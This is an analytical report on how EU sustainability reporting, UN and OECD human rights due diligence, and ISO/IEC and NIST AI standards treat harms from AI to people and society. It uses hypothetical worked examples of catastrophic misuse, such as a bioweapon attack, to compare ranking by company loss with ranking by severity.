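David Freiberg, Jean Rogers and George Serafeim made this argument in a 2020 Harvard Business School working paper. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the three expect pressure from stakeholders and regulation to turn harms into costs for the company, and present this as a prediction for researchers to test. A harm that investors can ignore today might therefore be material to them in five years.

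Some AI harms have followed this path. In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement over Facebook's use of face recognition, and Meta shut the system down eight months later. Companies also now disclose some AI risks more often in their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at incidents in which AI systems discriminated against groups of people or produced toxic content about them. Companies had failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of these cases before 2024, and in 3% since then.

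But companies disclosed the relevant risk for almost none of the incidents involving disinformation and similar harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that some of these harms may never become financially material. They lack the cost data to prove this, but their results count against the view that investor reporting will eventually cover every kind of harm.

Even when a harm becomes financially material, the company's losses may be far smaller than the victims'. In a catastrophe, pressure and regulation might also come only after people have died.

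### What the first reports treated as material

Nahrstedt read the 2024 sustainability reports of 241 large listed EU companies and recorded which of ten topics each company judged material. Four of the topics concern people.

| Topic | Companies that judged it material |
|---|---|
| Own workforce | 99.6% |
| Workers in the value chain | 71.0% |
| Consumers and end-users | 70.5% |
| Affected communities | 37.9% |

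Affected communities had the lowest figure of the ten topics. Among the 23 information technology companies, the figure was 21.7% (five companies). Allmendinger and colleagues see a similar pattern in US filings. Workers and customers deal with the company, while many people in affected communities are third parties.

Many software companies and banks may do little harm to any particular community, so the figures don't prove that companies overlooked such harm. Nine of the 11 utilities did judge the topic material, which suggests that companies report effects on communities when they build power lines or dams nearby.

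In another respect, the 37.9% is too high as a measure of reported harm. Nahrstedt counted a topic as material if the company reported any material harm, benefit, financial risk or opportunity under it, so a company that reported only its donations to local schools could be included in that figure. For communities and consumers, companies cited benefits more often than harms.

By the end of April 2026, Nahrstedt could compare new reports from 202 of the companies with their 2025 reports. The companies had dropped more financial risks and opportunities than impacts, and the number of material harms was roughly stable across all topics. This is modest evidence that the impact test matters, since a topic stays in the report if the company finds a material harm under it, even if the company no longer sees a financial risk. But the share of industrial companies reporting material harm to communities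 fell by 10.6 percentage points.

The process may also have led some companies to notice people they had left out. In PwC's *What's material now?*, a third of the companies studied had changed their view of whether affected communities were material, and 70% of those included a new impact on the rights of Indigenous peoples. PwC sells advice on these reports, so it has an interest in finding that they make a difference.

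These studies sorted reports by the standard topics, so they can't show how companies rated harm from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest comparing EU reports with the incidents they collected, to see whether the reports include the social harms missing from US filings. The largest US developers would be the obvious companies to start with, but the EU's rules for groups based outside the EU don't apply until the 2028 financial year.

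### The law after the Omnibus

The EU cut back the CSRD before most companies had to comply with it. According to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026), the original thresholds covered large companies that met two of three criteria: 250 employees, a €25 million balance sheet or €50 million in turnover. The Omnibus I Directive, which took effect on March 18, 2026, raised these thresholds steeply. Nahrstedt estimates that it exempted about 80% of the companies previously covered.

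| Where the company is based | Who must report | When the current rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| In the EU | Companies or groups with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees | Financial year 2027 |
| Outside the EU | Groups with more than €450 million in EU turnover in each of the last two years, and an EU subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million | Financial year 2028 |

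Member states have until March 19, 2027 to write the reporting changes into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). Large listed companies have been reporting since the 2024 financial year, but Mondaq's *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now* notes that member states may excuse some of them for 2025 and 2026. Under the revised standards, even the largest of these companies may omit the detailed disclosures on value chain workers, affected communities and consumers until they report on the 2027 financial year. These disclosures are the most likely to cover people harmed by an AI system.

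The EU published the revised standards on September 21, 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026), and companies can already use them for 2026. The standards keep double materiality but require much less information. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), EFRAG's draft cut the number of mandatory datapoints by 61%. Companies can now judge whether a whole topic is material from their business model and sector, generally without rating each impact. They can also withhold some information if disclosing it would seriously damage their commercial position.

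EFRAG estimated that its draft would save companies about €4.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, including savings in their value chains. It assessed the benefits to the reports' readers mainly in words because those benefits are hard to quantify. The Omnibus also dropped the plan for sector-specific standards, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (2026). The EU is therefore unlikely to add a standard for AI developers soon.

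Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each sell far more than €450 million a year in the EU, so the rules for non-EU groups should cover them if they have a large enough subsidiary or branch there. Some of their EU subsidiaries may have to report a year earlier, because the thresholds for EU companies also apply to individual companies, as Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic will be covered if their EU sales stay above €450 million for two years and one of their EU subsidiaries or branches passes the €200 million threshold. An EU developer such as Mistral must report only once it exceeds both the turnover and employee limits, so a developer with 300 employees is exempt however dangerous its models are.

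The separate standards for non-EU groups are still in draft. EFRAG's *Exposure Draft ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings* (2026), open for comment until October 31, would require them to report only their impacts. A US developer would therefore have to describe the harm it does to people, but not what that harm might cost its shareholders.

The draft would also let these groups limit their reports to EU-related impacts, except on climate. EU-related impacts are the effects of products sold in the EU and of activities there. A group could use this option only if it can meaningfully separate those impacts from the rest, for example because it designs products specifically for the EU market. A developer that sells the same model everywhere might not qualify and would then have to report on its impacts worldwide.

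### How a low-probability catastrophe would rate

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use its model to kill 100,000 people. The ESRS don't prescribe a scoring method, so the developer rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and treats scores of 10 or more as material. The attack scores 5, with a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1. Bad tax advice from the developer's chatbot scores 10, with a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 5, so the developer would report the tax advice and leave out the attack.

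The human rights rule should prevent this result. Mass killing plainly violates the right to life, so the developer can't use a low likelihood to outweigh the severity. This is a large improvement on a risk register that multiplies likelihood by severity. Scope also means the number of people affected, which the developer's finances don't limit, so a developer could report 100,000 deaths directly instead of as the loss of everything it owns.

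The rule has gaps, though. A financial crash that destroyed $5 trillion of wealth might not count as a human rights harm, so a company could leave it out of its report because it was unlikely. The standards also don't specify how unlikely a human rights harm has to be before a company can ignore it.

The developer might never rate the attack, because it doesn't have to assess every possible impact and can focus on areas where material impacts are "deemed likely to arise." It may also take into account existing safeguards that it can reasonably assume work, but not planned ones. A developer that trusts its filters against bioweapons questions could lower its ratings of the attack's severity and likelihood before deciding what to report.

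A developer that has published a policy on catastrophic risks would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to consider them. Under the ESRS, information from a company's own risk management counts as available without undue cost, and readers may need to know about an impact however well the company manages it. An auditor could reasonably ask why the sustainability report omits a danger that takes up much of the developer's safety policy.

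Materiality is a yes-or-no test, so even if the developer reports the attack, the 100,000 deaths could appear in the same list of material impacts as the tax advice. The developer would have no duty to spend more on preventing the deaths.

### Why reporting may not change decisions

EFRAG's text states that the ESRS "do not mandate behaviour" beyond reporting itself. Once the video platform has described the damage to public debate, it has met its obligation under these standards. The recommender brings in €300 million a year against expected fines of €60 million. Unless somebody reacts to the report, the platform has the same financial reason as before to keep the recommender.

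Advertisers could leave in response to the disclosure, or a regulator could use the platform's own description as a reason to investigate, and either would change the figures. There is some evidence that publicity can lead companies to reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit made them public. Outsiders had measured those gaps and could check whether the systems improved, whereas a company's own account of a diffuse harm gives readers much less to check. Allmendinger and colleagues also point out that disclosure holds a company accountable only if its recipients can impose consequences.

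Reporting could also change a company from within, since somebody has to collect the information and managers have to approve it. Nahrstedt cites research suggesting these assessments could make companies manage their social and environmental performance more systematically. But the ESRS don't require a company to copy its impact ratings into its risk register or allocate any of its safety budget based on them. The platform's sustainability team could rate the harm as severe while its risk team listed only a €60 million exposure to fines, and both teams would have followed their instructions. Any legal duty to reduce the harm has to come from other laws, such as the EU's due diligence directive.

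## Human rights due diligence and risk to people rather than the business

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for its harm to people's rights. Unlike sustainability reporting, it requires the company to act on what it finds. The standard version comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which its Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles apply to companies of every size and industry, but they aren't law.

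### Risks to rights-holders

Under Principle 17, a company's human rights risks are the harms it might do to rights-holders, the people whose human rights its activities may affect, regardless of what those harms cost the company. A company can include human rights due diligence in its ERM system if the due diligence "goes beyond simply identifying and managing material risks to the company itself." The ammonia plant's risk register would therefore need an entry for injuries to neighbors, even if the plant never expected to pay for them.

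Principle 19 covers what the company does with its findings. The company should make someone at the right level responsible for addressing each harm, and its budget and oversight should allow an effective response.

A company's duties depend on how it is involved in the harm. The examples in the table come from *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published by the OECD (2026), an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

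| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its AI model leaks users' private data | Stop or prevent the harm, and repair any damage |
| It contributes to the harm | It sells worker surveillance software to a company fined for union busting | Stop contributing, press the customer to stop, and help repair the damage |
| A business relationship links it to the harm | It buys training data from a supplier whose workers suffer from labeling graphic images | Press the supplier to change, with no duty to repair the damage itself |

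Under Principle 24, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become impossible to repair if it waited. Severity depends on scale, scope and irremediable character, the same three factors that EU reporting standards use. In a 2012 interpretive guide, the United Nations explained that financial compensation makes a harm less severe only if it can help restore the victims to their earlier situation, as a refund can for an overcharged customer but no payment can for someone who has died.

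### Three AI harms, ranked twice

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer with $5 billion in assets faces three possible harms. Its chatbot could quote wrong prices to 2 million shoppers, who would each overpay $20. Its hiring tool could wrongly reject 5,000 disabled applicants. Someone could also use its model to make a biological weapon that kills 100,000 people.

| Harm | Chance per year | Cost to the company | Expected loss | Rank by company loss | Rank by severity |
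|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prices | 90% | $40 million | $36 million | 1 | 3 |
| Biased hiring tool | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | 2 | 2 |
| Biological attack | 0.1% | $5 billion | $5 million | 3 | 1 |

The attack ranks last by company loss, because it is unlikely and the developer can't lose more than it owns, but first by severity, because it would kill a great many people and their deaths can't be reversed. The rejected applicants lose a job and perhaps months of income. The developer could reconsider them, but some would have taken worse jobs or moved away by then. The shoppers are the largest group, but each loses little and can get it back, and a $20 overcharge might not count as a human rights harm.

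The UN guide states that low probability "does not offset" high severity. It also rejects weighing the cost of preventing a harm against what the company would pay if held to account for it. In the example, a developer that did this would refuse to spend $8 million a year to prevent the attack because its own expected loss is only $5 million. The manager of the ammonia plant used the same reasoning to turn down the gas detectors.

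Putting irreversible harms first is practical because the developer can remedy the reversible ones later. If it works on preventing the attack this year and fixes the chatbot next year, it can still refund the shoppers, but if the attack happens while it is fixing the chatbot, it can't make up for the delay.

### How much likelihood should count

Taken literally, this rule could lead to silly priorities. A company can imagine a fatal accident involving almost any product, and it would have to address a one-in-a-billion chance of a death before the near-certain rejection of thousands of job applicants. The UN guide leaves some room to avoid this, because probability may help a company decide which potential harms to address first "in some circumstances." But low probability alone can't justify giving a severe harm less priority.

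The OECD gives likelihood a larger role, treating the significance of a harm as a function of both severity and likelihood. A developer facing one unlikely but very severe harm and another likely but less severe harm should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. NomoGaia's *Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026), a method for practitioners, uses a risk matrix of the likelihood and extent of harm to people.

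In the example, the attack still ranks first if the developer multiplies likelihood by the harm to people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, compared with 1,000 wrongly rejected applicants and $36 million in overcharges. At $10 million per death, the deaths alone come to $1 billion a year. The attack drops down the list only if the developer groups severity into a few bands, so that 100,000 deaths score the same as ten, and then multiplies the likelihood and severity ratings. The attack therefore ranks first mainly because the developer measures harm to people instead of loss to the company. The rule against discounting unlikely harms matters more when the company has no good estimate of the probability and might be tempted to enter a very small one.

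Neither method sets a point at which the developer has done enough. Under Principle 19, a company that may cause a harm should take "the necessary steps to cease or prevent" it. The UK's safety regulator, HSE, sets a level of risk below which it generally accepts that companies can stop reducing the risk, but the Guiding Principles don't. If the developer cut the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million, it could not tell from the principles whether to keep going.

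### Guidance for AI companies

The OECD's guidance covers companies that develop AI, companies that use it, and companies that supply developers with data, computing power or money. It is voluntary, but people can bring complaints under the wider OECD guidelines to government offices called National Contact Points.

The guidance's examples of potentially high-risk uses of AI begin with those that pose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A developer that isn't confident it can safely train a model as large as planned could train a smaller or weaker one. If a model has proved capable of causing harm and has been suspended, the developer should set strict conditions for returning it to service, and in extreme cases may have to retire it.

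The OECD also advises companies to consider weighing a safeguard against the benefits of deploying the system. That is reasonable for a medical tool that could save lives, but it is more permissive than the Guiding Principles, under which doing good in one area can't offset a failure to respect human rights in another.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, complains in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the final text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI." The OECD says it avoided tying the guidance to particular risks so that the guidance wouldn't go out of date. A fixed list would age quickly, but without one a company can more easily leave out a harm it would prefer not to find, and it can't rank a harm it never identified.

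The UN human rights office runs a separate project, B-Tech, on how to apply the Guiding Principles to technology. Its papers on generative AI include a taxonomy of human rights harms and an overview of company practice. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the project expects thorough due diligence by developers of advanced foundation models, which other companies build on, to be an important basis for managing risk along the whole chain. For example, if a developer finds that its model discriminates against disabled people, an employer using a hiring tool built on that model can benefit from the finding.

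### The French and EU laws

France made due diligence a legal duty in 2017, four years after the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people. Its duty of vigilance law applies to companies based in France that have at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a plan that maps serious risks to human rights, health, safety and the environment, including risks from subsidiaries and regular suppliers. A court can order a company to fix its plan, and victims can claim damages for harm that proper vigilance would have prevented, but they must prove that the company's failure caused the harm.

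The EU followed with the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024, then narrowed it through the Omnibus I Directive before companies had to comply. The amended version covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover. According to the European Parliament, member states have until July 26, 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies must comply by July 2029. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The amendment leaves civil liability to national law instead of setting a common EU rule.

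Companies begin with a scoping exercise, as Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I* describes it. They use information they can reasonably obtain to find the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, then examine those areas in depth. If they can't deal with everything at once, they set priorities by severity and likelihood, as the OECD recommends.

Like the EU's reporting thresholds, these depend on a company's size, not on how dangerous its products are. A US developer with 1,000 employees and €2 billion in EU sales would be covered, but a French developer with the same staff and sales would not. Neither the French nor the EU law would cover a small laboratory whose model could help someone make a pathogen. Under the Guiding Principles, by contrast, a small company that could do severe harm needs measures that match the severity of that harm.

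The directive also fits the misuse of AI poorly. It covers a company's own operations, those of its subsidiaries, its suppliers, and the partners that distribute, transport or store its products, but not the customers who use them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is a customer. A lawyer could argue that the decision to release the chatbot was part of the developer's own operations, but courts would have to settle that.

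### What has changed in practice

In December 2023, in a case a trade union brought under the French law, a Paris court found that the postal company La Poste had mapped its risks too generally to show which ones needed attention first. It ordered La Poste to write a proper risk map and improve its checks on subcontractors, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2025. But the judges refused to order the specific protective measures the union wanted, saying those choices belonged to the company. An earlier case, over TotalEnergies' oil project in Uganda and Tanzania, began in 2019, and the court dismissed it on procedural grounds in 2023. The law has therefore made at least one company improve its plan, but these cases do not show that it has made anyone safer.

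Benchmarks suggest that many companies do very little without outside pressure. In the 2020 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which scores large companies on what they publish, nearly half got no points for human rights due diligence. The OECD cites a 2023 benchmark in which only 47 of 150 technology companies had published principles for AI. Investors had been pressing companies that had none, and 14 more had published some. That suggests outside pressure works, though publishing principles is much easier than changing a product.

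Some technology companies have published assessments that did lead to changes. Several are by BSR, a nonprofit consultancy that companies hire for this work:

- In 2018 Facebook published BSR's assessment of its role in Myanmar, where the army had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country the year before. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. It had about 100 Burmese-speaking content reviewers by the end of that year.
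- In 2019 BSR assessed a Google tool that recognizes celebrities' faces in videos. Google offered it only to approved media customers, limited it to a set list of celebrities and let them opt out.
- In 2022 BSR found that Meta, Facebook's parent, had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, which was one reason it removed too much Arabic content. Meta then built a Hebrew version.

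Of the three cases, Google's shows the method at its best because the safeguards were part of the product from the start. Myanmar was the closest to a catastrophe, and the assessment there came after the killings. These cases also make the industry look better than it is, since companies choose what to release. Meta, for instance, published only a summary of its assessment of India.

### When everyone is a rights-holder

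The criterion of irremediability applies well to catastrophic AI harm. Compensation can't bring back the dead, so even a fully insured developer would have to rate an attack that killed 100,000 people as severe. Human extinction would be worse in scale, scope and irremediability.

Other parts of the method fit advanced AI less well. Under Principle 18, a company should consult the people it may harm to understand "the specific impacts on specific people." A mining company can do this by meeting the villagers who live beside its mine, but an AI developer can't meet everyone on Earth. The people it did meet would also disagree with each other. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a risk from advanced AI in the hope of a cure, while a healthy person might refuse the same risk.

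Future people can't be consulted, and it isn't clear how to count them. The UN guide includes people who "will be affected," such as the later victims of pollution, so a child born into a country ruined by an earlier disaster would count. But if everyone died, the people who would otherwise have been born would never exist, and it is hard to say whose rights the developer would have violated by preventing their birth. A company could still rank extinction first because of the billions of people alive today, but that ranking would leave out the loss of future lives, which some philosophers consider the largest part of the harm.

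Another problem is that remedies often fail even after ordinary harms. A UN working group wrote that remedies should be effective, "lest rights mean little in practice" (United Nations), but a report for the UN Human Rights Council quotes a description of national legal remedies for corporate abuses as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile." After a catastrophe, survivors might get medical care and a promise that the developer would shut the model down, but remedies could not help those who died, and extinction would leave no survivors.

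A developer's contribution may also be hard to establish. The OECD requires a contribution to be substantial. In one of its examples, a company sells surveillance software to a university for a study, and the university secretly uses it to monitor staff. The company does not contribute to that harm because it had no reason to expect it. A developer could make the same argument about a terrorist who posed as a biology student, though less convincingly if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could help make weapons. Cutting off the terrorist's access would be the kind of influence the OECD expects companies to use, but the developer could not do so if he had downloaded the model.

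The best reply to these objections is that the Guiding Principles say a company should remedy harm that has happened and prevent or reduce harm that might happen. If nobody could repair a harm afterward, the developer has more reason to prevent it. It doesn't have to wait for proof that it contributed, since due diligence covers harm to which it *may* contribute. If it can't consult the people at risk, it can consult independent experts, including human rights defenders, as Principle 18 suggests.

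Companies can also apply due diligence to harms with many causes and scattered victims. A draft guide by UNDP (2023), the UN's development agency, extends it to environmental damage on the grounds that UN member states recognized a right to a healthy environment in 2022. No single polluter causes climate change, and many of its victims aren't born yet, but a company can still measure and cut its emissions.

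This reply works well for deciding whether a catastrophe belongs on a developer's list and how high to rank it, but less well for deciding how much risk the developer may leave in place. Experts can estimate the chance of an attack and suggest safeguards, but they have no authority to accept the remaining risk for everyone else. On Canvey Island, elected ministers decided what risk the residents should live with. Under the Guiding Principles, a developer would make that decision itself unless a government stepped in.

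## Societal impact assessment in AI management standards

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is an international standard for managing AI in an organization, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. It requires an AI risk assessment, which starts from the company's own objectives for AI, and an AI system impact assessment, which covers consequences for individuals, groups and societies. The company must consider the impact assessment when it carries out the risk assessment, so harm to the public should be listed with its other AI risks. But the company decides which of those risks are acceptable.

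### Two assessments in one standard

The standard applies to organizations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Its main risk requirements are in clauses 6 and 8.

| Clause | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 6.1.1 | Set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable AI risks |
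| 6.1.2 | Identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, estimate the consequences for the company, individuals and societies, and compare the results with its criteria |
| 6.1.3 | Choose controls and get management to approve the risk that remains |
| 6.1.4 | Assess what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies, and consider the results in the risk assessment |
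| 8.2 and 8.4 | Repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes |

Clause 6.1.2 requires the company to estimate societal consequences only for risks it has already identified, and it identifies those by asking what could affect its AI objectives. Suppose a bank's objectives for a lending system are fewer defaults and faster decisions. If the system wrongly rejects applicants from one neighborhood, it may still meet both objectives, and the risk assessment could miss the harm to those applicants.

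The impact assessment should identify the rejected applicants, because clause 6.1.4 doesn't mention objectives. But the bank only has to "consider" that finding in its risk assessment, so it could conclude that the applicants have no bearing on its objectives. An auditor might object that clause 6.1.1 also requires the bank to plan how to "prevent or reduce undesired effects," though the clause doesn't specify who must find them undesirable.

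Annex A lists controls that companies can use to handle their risks. Four of them concern impact assessment: having a process for it (A.5.2), recording the results (A.5.3), assessing effects on individuals and groups (A.5.4), and assessing effects on society (A.5.5). A company can leave out a control if it justifies this in writing. But leaving out A.5.5 doesn't exempt it from clause 6.1.4, which also covers societies.

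Annex B gives examples of effects on society, including greenhouse gas emissions, lost jobs, election misinformation, national security and deaths caused by self-driving cars. It advises companies to analyze how people could misuse their systems. Its examples don't include weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty," omitting the words "on objectives" found in ISO 31000. A note lets companies adopt a definition that suits their sector, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, under which injuries count toward risk regardless of the company's objectives. As under ISO 31000, a developer can conform whether it builds its management system around public safety or sales.

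### How to carry out the impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to do the impact assessment. It is guidance, so a company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 without following it. ISO (2025) recommends repeating the assessment throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release.

The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), recommends that the company document the system, its data and models, where it will operate and whom it could affect. The company should also record the benefits and harms, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse, and the measures it will take. It should set its own thresholds for sensitive uses and scales for rating impacts.

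Companies can reserve full assessments for systems they consider high-risk, as long as they document what "high-risk" means. This is sensible for simple tools such as spell checkers, but a developer that wrongly classed a model as low-risk in a short screening would skip the fuller assessment that might have exposed the mistake. The draft also lists the company's risk appetite among the factors that can shape the process, so a limit set for business reasons can affect how hard the company looks for harm to other people.

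The definition of foreseeable misuse is a bigger problem for catastrophic harm. It covers misuse that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users," and lists children and elderly people as examples of users. This describes a driver who falls asleep in a partly automated car much better than a terrorist who poses as a biology student. A careful developer would assess the risk from terrorists anyway, but a developer that didn't could cite the definition to justify the omission.

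Companies may also see little commercial reason to do impact assessments well. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, an article on the standard by the UK technology trade association techUK, acknowledges that these assessments are hard to tie to commercial need. It adds that human rights are difficult to quantify and often "feared by organisations keen to make profit." However, Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025) reports that business risk managers inside companies increasingly ask for AI impact assessments, especially for generative AI.

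### One model through both assessments

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets sells a model that helps laboratories plan biology experiments. The developer's AI objectives are to give accurate answers, sign up 500 laboratories and obey the law. The impact assessment finds that the model would speed up drug research, but that a customer could also use it to make a pathogen and kill 100,000 people.

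The risk team accepts that such an attack would hinder the objectives, since no laboratory would buy the model afterward. It estimates the chance of an attack at 1 in 2,000 a year. The developer's criteria allow up to 1 in 1,000 a year for any event in the highest severity band. Its finance staff chose that limit because investors would tolerate that much risk of bankruptcy.

| Clause | What the developer records |
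|---|---|
| 6.1.4, impact assessment | An attack could kill 100,000 people |
| 6.1.2, consequences | For the company, the loss of $5 billion; for society, 100,000 deaths |
| 6.1.2, likelihood | 1 in 2,000 per year |
| 6.1.1, criterion | Up to 1 in 1,000 per year is acceptable |
| 6.1.2, comparison | **Acceptable** |
| 6.1.3, approval | The head of the product division accepts the remaining risk |

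The developer has done better than most companies that keep a risk register, because it has recorded the deaths as deaths and at their full number. But the criterion limits only how often the company may risk its own survival, so the attack would pass just as easily if it killed a million people.

Checking customers' identities would cost $20 million a year and halve the chance of an attack. The checks would save an average of 25 lives a year, at $800,000 each, but would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $1.25 million. Since the risk already meets the criterion, the developer can skip the checks and still conform to the standard.

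Extending the UK safety regulator's limit for industrial accidents to 100,000 deaths gives a maximum frequency of 1 in 10 million a year. The attack would be 5,000 times more frequent than that. A developer that adopted this limit would also conform to ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer who saw only the two developers' certificates couldn't tell which one had adopted the limit. The standard does require a commitment to meet applicable legal requirements, so the choice of limit is left to the company only where the law doesn't set one.

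### Who decides what is acceptable

ISO/IEC 23894 gives companies more detailed guidance on AI risk, following the structure of ISO 31000. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), has the governing body, usually the board, define the overall risk appetite and leaves managers to identify, assess and treat individual risks. It warns that AI may affect more people than a company first expects, including "other parts of a society," and recommends talking to a wide range of outside groups. Those groups can raise concerns with the board, but the board still decides how much risk the company will accept.

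The person who accepts a risk may not be on the board or even report to it. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company apply its management system to only part of the business, and "top management" then means the people who run that part. In the example, the head of a product division could therefore accept a risk that might kill 100,000 people. CEN-CENELEC advises companies to pass problems from individual AI projects up to the strategic level, which should make this less likely.

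In the United States, the most widely used equivalent is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It sorts harm into three categories:

- harm to people, including their rights, safety and economic opportunities, discrimination against groups, and damage to democratic participation
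- harm to an organization, including its operations, finances and reputation
- harm to an ecosystem, meaning connected systems such as global finance, supply chains and the natural environment

The last category fills a gap in several other frameworks because it clearly covers a financial crash, which safety standards and human rights rules may miss. Because effects on the organization are a separate category, a company can't complete the assessment by recording the crash only as a fall in its own share price.

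NIST doesn't prescribe how much of any of these harms a company may risk. But when catastrophic risks are present, it advises companies to safely stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage those risks sufficiently. This advice is stronger than anything in ISO/IEC 42001's risk clauses, which never require a company to stop. However, it isn't binding, and each company judges for itself what is sufficient.

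A table on NIST's website matches the clauses of ISO/IEC 42005 to the steps of the NIST framework. Several clauses match the steps for measuring and tracking risks, but none match the steps for prioritizing and responding to them. A company can therefore complete a thorough impact assessment under the standard before anyone has decided what to do about the results.

### What a certificate covers

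A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 attests that a company's management system meets the standard within a stated scope, not that any model is safe or that the remaining risk is small. According to the consultancy ISO Quality Services (2026), auditors look for an approach that is "clear, consistent, and applied in practice," with suitable controls and a named owner for each risk. The biology developer could meet all these expectations and still accept the risk of the attack.

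A company chooses what its certification covers. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced a certificate for four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers can run models from several developers. Anthropic announced certification of its own AI management system in January 2025. A bank that runs another company's model on Bedrock can't infer from Amazon's certificate how the model's developer assessed its risks. A developer could also certify its commercial service and leave out an experimental model that only its staff use, so the certificate's scope statement is more informative than the certification logo.

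Certification bodies need to understand AI to judge whether a company has overlooked something. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems. Auditors who understand AI better would be more likely to challenge an implausible estimate of the chance of an attack, but they still couldn't fail a developer merely for accepting more risk than they would.

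There is little evidence on the quality of the assessments, and most of it comes from organizations that sell standards, audits or advice. Adams's *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001* reports that early adopters told the British Standards Institution they worried about biased systems, unexplainable results, staff who trust AI too readily, false answers, ownership of data, and leaks of confidential information. Bias can seriously harm people outside the company, but several of the other worries are mainly about risks to the business.

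The adopters found it hard to quantify risk, partly because the consequences for customers or wider society weren't immediately clear. Few had added to their existing monitoring, and some monitored their AI systems only ad hoc. The adopters also wanted controls that matched their risk appetite and didn't stifle innovation. The British Standards Institution sells the standard, so it has little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses. The weaknesses may also be temporary, since many of the companies had only just begun using the standard.

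In an example given by Schellman, a firm that assesses companies for certification, the AI risk consultancy StackAware used an assessment to identify cybersecurity risks to itself, along with the potential for political bias, infringement of other people's copyright, and model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on AI-generated material. At least one company therefore looked beyond its own losses, but a small consultancy's list is weak evidence of how a developer of advanced models would rate the risk of a pathogen.

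Outsiders can seldom check a company's AI impact assessments, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to document them but to share them only "where appropriate," with parties the company selects. If certified developers published their assessments, researchers could compare them with recorded AI incidents, as Allmendinger and colleagues did with US securities filings.

### Catastrophic risk in AI guidance since 2022

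While NIST was drafting its framework, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) proposed text for it in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They recommended that companies include the factors that could lead to a catastrophe in both their risk assessments and their impact assessments. One of their examples was a flaw in a general-purpose model that made systems fail in many industries at once.

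They argued for this partly on the grounds that a catastrophe could also harm the organization that caused it. They also wanted guidance that companies could use within their existing ERM systems without unreasonable costs. Appealing to a company's own losses was a practical way to persuade risk managers, who already want to avoid ruin. But a developer can't lose more than it owns, so its potential losses can justify listing a catastrophe as a risk without justifying the effort needed to prevent it.

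The scale they proposed for rating impacts has a similar weakness, because it can give the ruin of one company and the ruin of a country the same rating. They adapted it from a NIST guide to cybersecurity risk, replacing "Nation" with "Nation or society as a whole" and adding factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences. In the original guide, an event gets the highest rating if it could have multiple severe or catastrophic effects on the organization, individuals, other organizations *or* the nation.

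Barrett and colleagues dealt with uncertainty more successfully. They wanted companies to document their efforts to find and reduce a risk even when nobody could yet measure its probability or consequences. A developer then couldn't leave out a possible attack just because it couldn't quantify the risk. They also expected their voluntary guidance to have some legal force, because courts and insurers might treat reasonable use of it as evidence of due care.

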